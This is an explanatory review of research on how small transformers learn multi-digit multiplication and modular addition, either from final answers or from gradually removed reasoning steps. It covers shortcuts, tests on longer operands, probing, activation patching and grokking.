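# Learning arithmetic from final answers or from removed reasoning steps: longer operands, shortcuts and what is found inside the models

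## Algorithms, shortcuts and the two ways of training

Researchers have trained many small transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models, to add and multiply whole numbers. Arithmetic is a good testbed because, as *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) notes, a program can verify every answer and the mistakes help show what went wrong. Researchers can also compare the models with a known algorithm, the column method taught in schools, which gives the right answer for numbers of any length. A transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers correctly might carry out something equivalent to that method, or it might exploit regularities that hold for the numbers in its training data but not for others.

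What a network learns depends partly on what its training examples contain. They can consist of only questions and final answers, or they can start with written working that researchers gradually remove until the network has to produce the answer directly. Small transformers trained with gradually removed working have learned four-digit multiplication, while those trained on answers alone failed almost every problem. Even when a network solves every four-digit problem, researchers need to test it on longer numbers and examine its internal computation to find out whether it has learned the general method.

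### How a transformer produces an answer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens. In small arithmetic experiments a token is usually one digit or one sign. For each token the network holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, which changes as it passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a standard layer as two additions, where h is the hidden state that enters the layer:

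h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head compares the current position with the positions before it, turns the comparison into weights that add up to one, and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A head that puts its weight on two digits of the question copies information about both to the position where the network uses it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. Because both parts add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, a later layer can use what an earlier one added.

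After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to score every possible next token. It outputs a digit, appends it to the text and runs again for the next digit. Each answer digit therefore gets one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it outputs that digit. Writing out intermediate steps loosens this limit because each extra token adds a pass, and later passes can use what was written. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit reasoning, which the model writes out, from implicit reasoning, which takes place entirely in the hidden states.

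### Two training routes with the same last stage

In final-answer training, an example such as 12 × 34 = 408 contains only the question and the answer. Researchers commonly write the digits in reverse, units digit first, because carries run in that direction, so this example becomes 21 × 43 = 804. Training adjusts the network to make the answer y more probable given the question x, by minimising −log P(y | x).

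*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) begins with training examples that include written intermediate steps, usually called chain-of-thought (CoT). In the example here, these steps, z, are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, written with reversed digits as 84 + 063. The network first learns to write the steps and the answer together, by minimising −log P(y, z | x). Deng and colleagues then delete tokens from the front of the steps while training continues. Once all the steps are gone, training again minimises −log P(y | x). They call this method stepwise internalisation, and the result is implicit chain-of-thought, meaning that the network was trained on written steps but no longer writes them.

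Both routes are supervised, meaning that every example contains the text the network should produce. Both end on the same format, and at test time both networks get the same question and one pass per answer digit. Training with removed steps therefore gives the network no extra computation when it answers. Deng and colleagues point out that written steps ordinarily guide the network during training and serve as a scratchpad during use. Stepwise internalisation keeps only the guidance, so any advantage it has must lie in the trained weights.

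Papers use different names for final-answer training. Deng and colleagues call it "No CoT", and Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, call it end-to-end training. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, call it standard fine-tuning, although fine-tuning normally means further training of a network that has already learned from a large body of general text. Deng and colleagues did start with such a network, GPT-2 Small, but Bai and colleagues trained both of their networks from scratch, partly to rule out any influence from earlier training.

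### Column multiplication, worked through

Number the digits of each operand from the lowest up: a_0, a_1 and so on for one, b_0, b_1 and so on for the other. A partial product is the product of one digit from each operand, and a_i × b_j belongs in column i + j. Bai and colleagues set out the method in these equations (with v_k for what they write as c with a hat):

- Column sum: s_k = the sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k
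- Running column value: v_k = s_k + r_(k−1), where r_(k−1) is the incoming carry and the first carry is 0
- Answer digit: c_k = v_k mod 10, the remainder after division by 10
- Outgoing carry: r_k = the whole-number part of v_k / 10

Their example problem, 8331 × 5015, goes as follows.

| Column | Partial products | Sum | Carry in | Running value | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
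| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits, read from bottom to top, give 41779965. The running value determines both the digit and the next carry, so it contains all the information needed from earlier columns. It is therefore an obvious quantity to look for inside a network.

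A single formula gives the running value for any column without passing carries along one at a time. For column 3, it adds the column's own sum to the earlier sums, dividing by another factor of ten for each step back: 48 + 18/10 + 16/100 + 5/1000 = 49.965. The whole-number part is 49, as in the table. Each step back counts for a tenth as much, though a small contribution can still raise the total to the next whole number.

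The middle digits of the product are the hardest to get right. The lowest answer digit depends on two digits of the question, the next on four, the next on six, and from column 3 onwards every answer digit depends on all eight. The leading answer digits depend only slightly on most of those eight, however, because the leading digits of the operands nearly determine them. Changing 8331 to 8332 turns the product into 41784980, and changing it to 7331 gives 36764965. Only columns 3 and 4 change in both cases. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that, in general, the middle digits of a product are the most sensitive to changes in the input, and that transformers without chain-of-thought lose accuracy there even when they get both ends exactly right.

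Bai and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of long-range dependency, since a middle digit depends on the whole question. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the long range comes from how the problem is laid out, not from multiplication itself, since a child doing long multiplication handles two digits and a carry at a time. The two views can be reconciled, because the answer digit does depend on distant inputs, but a different layout can break that dependence into short steps.

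Addition is easier than multiplication in every respect. Each column adds one digit from each operand and a carry, for a total of at most 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. In 9999 × 9999, the column total reaches 350 and the carry reaches 35. A sum is also at most one digit longer than its longer operand, as *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) notes, while a product can have as many digits as both operands combined. A carry in addition can still pass through many columns, but only if the two digits in each sum to 9, which happens on average in one column in ten when the digits are random.

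### What a network may have learned

Suppose a network adds by this rule: in each column, add the two digits, and add 1 more if the digits one column to the right sum to 10 or more. The rule misses any carry that started further back, so for 4999 + 5001 it gives 9900 instead of 10000. It still gets about 87% of sums entirely right on random four-digit operands, because long carries are uncommon.

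A rule like this is a statistical shortcut. It predicts answers well on numbers like those in training, but it is not addition, and it fails when the mix of inputs changes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network relied on location, so it still did well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

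A computation can also be correct but work at only one length. A network might have an exact way to compute each of the eight answer positions in a four-digit product but no way to compute the ninth and tenth positions that five-digit operands can require. Five-digit operands can also produce running values as high as 440, while those in four-digit training never exceed 350. Such a network calculates four-digit products exactly, but it lacks the single step that the column method repeats in every column until the digits run out. A network needs some equivalent of that repeated step to have a procedure that extends to any length.

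Tsilivis and colleagues count a network as having internalised a procedure only if it gives the same output as the step-by-step version on every input, and does so faster. No finite test can establish agreement on every input, so in practice researchers rely on a sample of problems and whatever they can find out about the mechanism.

The literature uses "shortcut" in two senses. Geirhos and colleagues use it for a rule that fails outside familiar conditions. Pan and colleagues use it in much the same way, for surface correlations that let a language model skip the intermediate steps. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), a shortcut is a solution that reproduces a step-by-step process exactly but needs far fewer layers than the process has steps. The scaled-down sum that gave 49.965 above is a shortcut in this second sense, because it replaces a chain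 of carries with one addition and is always correct. "Shallow parallel solution" is a less ambiguous name for this kind of shortcut.

Both senses of "shortcut" can apply to the same network. A shallow solution often computes an intermediate quantity of its own, such as a total count, and the network may correctly handle only the values of that quantity that were common in training. Liu and colleagues observe that a partly learned shallow solution can then behave like a statistical shortcut.

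### Scores and tests

Exact match is the share of problems in which every digit of the answer is right. Digit accuracy is the share of individual digits that are right, and it can be high even when exact match is close to zero. If a network always gets six of eight digits right and guesses the other two at random, its digit accuracy is (6 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 8 = 77.5%. Both guesses are right only one time in a hundred, so its exact match is 1%.

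Bai and colleagues reported similar figures for final-answer training, with about 81% of digits but only about 1% of whole answers correct. If errors were independent across the eight digits, 81% digit accuracy would give an exact match 18.5% of the time (0.81⁸). The observed rate is far lower, which suggests that nearly every answer contained at least one error. This is possible because 81% digit accuracy means an average of about 1.5 wrong digits per answer.

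A held-out test uses problems that were absent from training but drawn in the same way. A high score on it rules out plain memorisation. Deng and colleagues trained on 808,000 examples, about one in a hundred of the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a network that only stored answers would fail nearly all the new problems. A high score does not rule out a statistical shortcut that works well on the training distribution, and it does not show how the network performs on other lengths. Deng and colleagues tested only operands of exactly the trained length.

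A longer-operand test uses numbers with more digits than any in training. Success is good evidence that the model has learned a procedure that works on longer numbers, at least up to the lengths tested. Failure is harder to interpret, because a statistical shortcut and an exact method for four-digit numbers can both fail at five digits. To tell them apart, researchers can keep the length fixed and change the mix of problems, for example by choosing sums with long carry chains, or they can examine the network's internal computations.

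### What a probe and a patch can show

A linear probe is a formula fitted to read some quantity from hidden states. Bai and colleagues probed for the running column value, v_k. For each column, they fitted one list of weights so that the weighted sum of the hidden state's entries was as close as possible to v_k. A small error on problems outside the fitting data means that the hidden state contains the value in an easily readable form.

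A probe's success shows that hidden states correlate with a value, but doesn't guarantee that the network uses the value to produce its output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method, since researchers train the probe separately from the network. The score may also come from fitting the probe itself. One check is to refit the probe with randomly assigned labels and see how much of the score remains.

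In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for people's birth years to the hidden states of the language model Llama-2-7B. The probe with no penalty on large weights fitted the data best. But when they replaced the part of one person's hidden state that this probe reads with the same part from another person's, the model's answer barely moved towards the other person's decade. The error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. A probe with a suitable penalty fitted less well, but replacing the part it read cut the error to 7.1. A failed probe also doesn't prove that a hidden state has no effect on the answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of networks that count objects in images, swapping some hidden states changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

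Swapping hidden states in this way is called activation patching, and it directly tests whether the network uses the information they hold. *PatchLens* (2026) describes three runs of the network: one on a source input, one on a slightly different target input, and a third on the target with one hidden state replaced by the corresponding state from the source run. For example, the hidden state at the position that produces column 3 may hold the running value, which is 49 for 8331 × 5015 and 54 for 8332 × 5015. If it does, copying that state from the 8331 run into the 8332 run should change the column 3 digit from 4 to 9. If the network also takes its carry from that state, the column 4 digit should change from 8 to 7. If only the column 3 digit changes, that would suggest the carry travels by another path.

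Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying a state from a run with the desired behaviour into one without it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the state is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. For example, if two heads each supply the same partial product, disabling either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary.

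Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of inputs tested. A patch that works on four-digit products is evidence about the mechanism for those products, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether the same mechanism operates on five digits.

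## Four-digit multiplication trained on final answers

Bai and colleagues trained a small network, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems, with every number written units digit first. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole products. Its scores levelled off after 13 passes through the data (epochs) and were the same after 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better, getting about 80% of digits and 1% of whole products right.

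The two-layer network did as badly on its training problems as on new ones, so it had not simply memorised its examples. It was large enough for the task, since the same architecture got every product right on a test of 1,000 problems when Bai and colleagues trained it with written steps that they gradually removed. Training on final answers alone did not produce weights that solve the task, even though such weights exist.

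### Outer digits first, middle digits never

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss for each answer digit. The loss is high when the network gives the correct digit a low probability. They also tracked the size of the gradient, which is computed from the loss and determines how training adjusts the weights. The loss for the two lowest digits, c_0 and c_1, fell to nearly zero almost at once, followed by the loss for the leading digit, c_7. The network learned c_2 later. The losses for c_3 to c_6 levelled off and stayed there, although by then only these four digits still produced a gradient.

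This order follows how much of the operands each answer digit depends on. The network learned c_7 early because the operands' leading digits nearly determine it. It still learned something about the middle digits, c_3 to c_6. If the other four digits were always right, an overall average of 81% means the middle four averaged about 62% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from random guessing.

Much larger models show the same pattern. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) describes training the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on products of three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was above 95% for digits at both ends of the answer and fell to about 10% in the middle, with a deeper dip for longer operands. The training sets were small, with 6,480 to 64,800 examples. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers learn the answer's digits from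 both ends at once even when one operand has a single digit and the other has 40 or 50.

*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) located the difficulty more precisely by having a one-layer network multiply five-digit numbers by multipliers with some digits fixed at zero. When only the multiplier's units digit could vary, the network got 99.3% of products right with the answer written units first. When the multiplier's first and last digits could both vary, the score fell to 22.0%.

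In long multiplication, a multiplier such as 30007 produces two rows of working, one for the 3 and one for the 7, which overlap in two columns. The network's accuracy was 34.4% and 42.5% in those columns, but at least 96% in each of the other eight. It could evidently use digits from anywhere in the question, but often failed where it had to add products from two rows. When all five multiplier digits could vary, it got no products right. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) trained a small model to write out its working. That model computed single-digit products correctly but also failed at addition when it had to add as many as nine terms in one step.

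### Was training stuck in a local optimum?

Bai and colleagues conclude that final-answer training reaches a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small adjustment improves even though a better setting exists. In their account, the network then lacks the long-range dependencies that the middle digits require. Two measurements support the second claim. First, they replaced one operand digit at random and recorded how much the network's scores for each answer digit changed, using 1,000 problems for each pairing of operand digit and answer digit. The middle answer digits did not respond properly to the earlier operand digits on which they depend. Second, linear probes for the running column value had much larger errors on this network than on the network trained with removed steps.

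The evidence for a local optimum in the strict sense is weaker. A loss that stays level for 60 epochs could also mean that training is crossing a long, nearly flat region and that the loss would eventually fall. Qiu and colleagues saw a short plateau like this when they trained a network to multiply by a single digit. The loss on problems that required adding a carry stayed level at first, and fell only after the network had learned to compute carries. Either way, training made no progress on the middle digits in the small network or the large one.

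A likely reason is that a partly correct calculation barely lowers the loss on a final digit. Column 3 of a four-digit product contains four partial products and a carry. If the network has computed three of the partial products, the fourth can still be anything from 0 to 81. The last digit of the total therefore remains almost completely uncertain, and training does little to preserve the three correct products. This explanation goes beyond what Bai and colleagues tested directly, but it fits both their repair and the later successes with easier problems.

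### Adding the running column value as a target

The repair keeps the two-layer network and the final-answer format but adds a second training target. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear formula, or regression head, to each of two attention heads in the second layer. At the position where the network produces answer digit k, each formula takes a weighted sum of its attention head's output, z_k, and training pushes that number towards the running column value v_k. The full objective is:

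total loss = answer loss + λ × average of (z_k − v_k)²

The average is over the eight columns and the two heads, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. For 8331 × 5015, the network now has to produce 49 internally for column 3, where the answer shows only a 9. The squared error also rewards partial progress, because an estimate of 45 has a smaller error than 20, even though both give the wrong digit.

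With this addition the network reached 99% accuracy. It again learned c_0, c_1 and c_7 first, but then went on to learn c_2, c_3, c_4 and c_6, and finally c_5. Its attention patterns resembled those of the network trained with removed steps, except that one head attended to all the operand digits needed for a column at once. Bai and colleagues had not seen this in the other network.

Bai and colleagues describe this as learning multiplication without chain-of-thought supervision, and the network does never see written steps. But the researchers supplied the running value, an intermediate result of the column method, for every column of every training problem. They had to know the method to choose this target, and they acknowledge that the repair is specific to this task. The experiment therefore shows that a two-layer network can learn four-digit multiplication when training rewards the right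 intermediate quantity, but not that it can do so from answers alone.

### Larger networks and more data

Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters, on 808,000 products, ten times as many as Bai and colleagues used. The dataset, including its reversed digits, comes from an earlier paper, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Trained on answers alone, GPT-2 Small solved 29% of four-digit problems, 1% of five-digit problems and none with seven or nine digits. The improvement from 1% to 29% at four digits could come from the extra data, the network's earlier training on text or its greater width, since no experiment varied these separately. Depth alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network stayed at 1%.

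A much larger effort did better. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, trained a family of models called MathGLM on mixed arithmetic and reported almost 100% accuracy for the version with 2 billion parameters. Marcus, in *Math is hard*, a critical commentary on the paper, puts the training set at 50 million records, ranging from single operations to more complex expressions. Deng and colleagues list these scores for multiplication:

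| MathGLM model | Four-digit | Five-digit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 80% | 56% |
| 500 million parameters | 90% | 60% |
| 2 billion parameters | 95% | 90% |

The code page for *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* reports scores of 61% for a version of MathGLM with 10 million parameters and 93% for the largest version on a broader test of 9,592 arithmetic problems. Marcus objects that multiplication has one right answer and no partial credit, so a model that often gets it wrong has not solved the problem. The remaining errors are evidence that MathGLM does not carry out an exact procedure, but 95% is far above the 1% that Bai and colleagues observed.

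MathGLM is a less clear case of training on final answers alone. Deng and colleagues classify it as a model without intermediate steps, whereas Qiu and colleagues describe it as taught step by step. Both descriptions can be right if the model works through a compound expression one operation at a time but answers each multiplication directly. In that case, its training would still have included more than isolated questions and answers.

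### Easier problems and a more regular format

Learning four-digit multiplication from final answers does not require a large model. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a randomly initialized network the size of GPT-2 Small for 300 epochs on 300,000 questions and answers. They chose the length of each operand independently, with equal probability, from one to five digits, so the training set contains many easy problems and only about 12,000 products of two four-digit numbers.

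Shen and colleagues' network solved only 8% of four-digit problems when trained on a mixture of short and long operands in ordinary notation, although Deng and colleagues attribute the work's success to that mixture. Writing the product with its units digit first raised accuracy to 28%. Padding every number with zeros to a fixed length instead, so that 1001 became 01001, raised it to 73%. The two changes together gave 100% at both four and five digits, though Shen and colleagues tested only 100 problems for each pair of operand lengths.

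Padding helps because it puts the units digit, the tens digit and so on in the same position in every problem. Without it, the network first has to find the multiplication sign and work out which digits belong together. Reversal helps because the network can use the digits it has already written to work out carries. In the tens column of 47134 × 9, an example from Qiu and colleagues, 3 × 9 is 27 and the incoming carry can be at most 8, so the total lies between 27 and 35. Once the network has written 0 for this column, the total must be 30 and the next carry 3. When both operands have four digits, the carry can be as large as 35, so the written digit narrows down the total but doesn't determine it.

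When the network was trained on operands of up to 15 digits in the padded and reversed format, its accuracy was 100% at 12 × 12 digits, 95% at 14 × 14 and 84% at 15 × 15. But when Shen and colleagues raised the maximum to 20 digits with the same number of examples, accuracy was only 81% at 4 × 4 and 2% at 5 × 5. They had not tuned the training settings, and suggest that more data or a better mix of lengths might help.

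Bai et al. and Deng et al. already used a regular format, which helps. All operands in a given experiment had the same length, so the digits lined up, and the answers were written units first. But their data lacked easy problems. Shen et al. tested how much easy problems matter by varying how often a one-digit operand appeared, using the padded and reversed format with up to ten digits. When about 8% of problems had at least one such operand, the network scored 97% at 10 × 10 digits. When about 4% did, it still scored 100% at 4 × 4 but got none right at 10 × 10. With no one-digit operands, it scored zero even at 4 × 4.

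If the main obstacle is the lack of credit for partial work, training on problems with one-digit multipliers would help. Each column in these problems has only one partial product and a small carry, so a network that learns a single entry of the multiplication table immediately gets more digits right. It can then use that knowledge on harder problems.

Shen and colleagues also tried to connect the easy and hard cases more directly. They left out the padding and replaced every third problem with one that used a new symbol, meaning "multiply the first number by the last digit of the second". Accuracy at five digits rose to 98%, compared with 17% when every third problem was an ordinary multiplication by one digit. Each example was still a question and its answer, but the answers to the new questions were the first row of working for a full multiplication. Training on final answers can therefore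 include intermediate steps.

Qiu and colleagues reached a similar result at five digits by combining a deeper network, reversed answers and a larger share of problems whose multiplier had only one nonzero digit. Accuracy was 1.6% with depth alone, 8.7% with depth and reversal, and 99.9% with all three. Adding these easier problems did not help a one-layer network, and adding too many hurt deeper ones. A network trained only on the hard problems also did badly on one-digit multipliers, so it had not learned even the components of the calculation.

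*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is only weak evidence that depth and reversal are enough without easy problems. It reports 79.1% for depth alone and 99.9% for depth with reversal, and does not list easy problems among the changes. But both figures are identical to those for 12-layer networks in the 2024 paper, where the comparison of depths seems to have included easy problems throughout. The later paper may be reporting the same networks without mentioning the easy problems.

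The main results compare as follows. All scores are exact match.

| Source and network | Training problems | Format | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: 2 layers, from scratch | 80,800, all four-digit | Reversed | About 1% | Not tested |
| Deng and colleagues: GPT-2 Small, already trained on text | 808,000 for each length, no shorter operands | Reversed | 29% | 1% |
| Yang and colleagues: MathGLM, 2 billion parameters | 50 million records of mixed arithmetic | Not compared | 95% | 90% |
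| Shen and colleagues: GPT-2 Small size, from scratch | 300,000, one to five digits | Ordinary | 8% | 1% |
| Shen and colleagues: same network | Same mix of lengths | Padded and reversed | 100% | 100% |
| Qiu and colleagues (2024): deeper network | Five-digit, no added easy problems | Reversed | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Qiu and colleagues (2024): deeper network | Five-digit, with added easy problems | Reversed | Not tested | 99.9% |

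The failure that Bai and colleagues studied is therefore specific to training only on full-length problems, with only the answer digits as the training signal. The evidence that this method fails is strong, since greater depth and longer training made no difference and even ten times the data left most problems unsolved. Final-answer training can still succeed under other conditions. The networks of Shen and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues were also trained without written steps, yet they multiplied five-digit numbers almost perfectly once their training included enough easy problems in a suitable format.

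### What the successful networks learned

The internal evidence for these successes covers only simple cases. Qiu and colleagues examined a one-layer network with three attention heads that multiplied five-digit numbers by a single digit. In the 2026 paper, they replaced each head's output with its average over the whole dataset, which removes the head's information about the particular problem. Disabling one head this way raised the average loss on basic digit products from almost zero to 5.6, while disabling either of the others raised it to no more than 0.7. A second head was similarly important for computing carries, and the third for carries that depend on earlier carries. This is causal evidence that the heads perform different parts of the calculation when the multiplier has one digit, but neither group identified how its networks multiplied two long numbers.

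Tests on longer operands are also rare. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024), a small transformer trained on answers to two-, three- and four-digit problems scored 98.9% at three digits and 80.5% at four, but 0% at every length from five to nine. Another, trained only on three-digit problems, scored 96.4% at two digits and 0% at four. Shen and colleagues tested multiplication only up to the longest operands in each training set, so their 95% at 14 digits is accuracy at a trained length. The padded format that made this result possible has no room for an extra digit.

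## Networks trained on answers in which an algorithm was found

Researchers have worked out much of the internal procedure of some networks trained only on questions and answers. The clearest case is modular addition, which has no carries. The evidence is weaker for ordinary addition, which has small carries, and weaker still for multiplication, which has much larger ones.

### Modular addition

Modular addition divides a sum by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because 13 divided by 12 leaves 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was a single token, so the input contained no digits and the network had to learn from the examples how the numbers relate.

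The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training problem right while its accuracy on the other problems stayed low, as one would expect if it had memorised its examples. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

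The trained network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. For example, if the ten digits are spaced 36° apart, 7 sits at 252° and 8 at 288°. Their angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. This is the last digit of 7 + 8 = 15. The carry is lost because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

A network can store an angle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. For modulus 113, the number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit on the circle. These coordinates are called Fourier features, after the mathematics of breaking a pattern into waves. To add two angles, the network uses the identities taught in trigonometry:

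cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

A single circle would barely separate the correct answer from its neighbours. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the scores. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2, because numbers that are close on one circle are far apart on another.

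Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing or replacing parts of the computation. When they deleted every wave pattern in the output scores except those at the five frequencies, the loss on unseen problems fell by 70%, so the deleted parts had only been adding noise. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss significantly. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their activity with that formula raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the cosine and sine for each frequency raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

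### What happened before test accuracy rose

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two versions of the loss to measure how far the procedure had developed at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output scores, and falls when these frequencies alone are enough to solve the problems. Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and is measured on the training problems. It rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers and starts relying on the circles.

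| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The general procedure therefore developed gradually over about 8,000 passes, while test accuracy did not reflect it. Test accuracy jumped late, when the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, seems to drive this change, because the circles solve the whole table with smaller weights than memorisation needs. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the losses on training and unseen problems fell together.

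*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a simpler network, which has two fully connected layers and adds modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and one comes to dominate, usually the one that starts out strongest and whose input and output waves are best aligned. No single neuron computes the sum reliably, but the errors of many neurons largely cancel, as in a majority vote. He and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, false peaks remain at 2a and 2b, but each is only half the height of the peak at a + b.

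The timeline reported by He and colleagues differs somewhat from that of Nanda and colleagues, who found that the eventual frequencies played no part during memorisation. In He and colleagues' network, frequencies were already growing during memorisation, so the memorised solution was a noisy version of the final one. At that stage the network could also answer b + a if it had trained on a + b, but it failed on pairs that were new in both orders. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, quickly at first and then slowly. Both groups agree that generalisation began inside the network before it scored well on unseen problems.

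These internal measures are of limited use for forecasting. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of the same training run. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

The result shows that a network can learn an exact procedure from answers alone, even when it could memorise all its training examples. But the task is a closed table with one token per number, so the network can't be tested on longer operands, and the procedure passes no information from one column to the next.

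### Equal accuracy from different procedures

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position the same fixed attention weight. Both reached 100% accuracy and represented numbers as points on circles, but they used the circles to compute the sum in different ways.

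The network with ordinary attention added angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. This requires multiplying coordinates of the two inputs, which attention can do. The network with fixed attention instead used the pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the pairs 0 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all give 1, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can identify the answer from the thin double slice that contains the midpoint.

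The pizza algorithm, unlike the clock algorithm, has trouble with two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. On the twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint although their answers are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to classify. The network compensates by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the clock network.

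They devised two tests to distinguish the algorithms without using accuracy. In the pizza algorithm, only the average of the inputs matters, so a small change to either input should affect the output in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other. The pizza network should also give less confident answers when the inputs are far apart on the circle. A formula that includes this effect explained about 99% of the variation in one circle's output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

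Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at different points between fixed and fully learned. The networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm where attention was weak and the clock algorithm where it was strong, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, each on different circles.

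The circle may be less universal than these examples suggest, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged their embeddings, the vectors that first represent the input tokens, in a circle. The share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The criterion was strict, requiring an almost perfect match to pure waves, but some of the networks that failed it arranged numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

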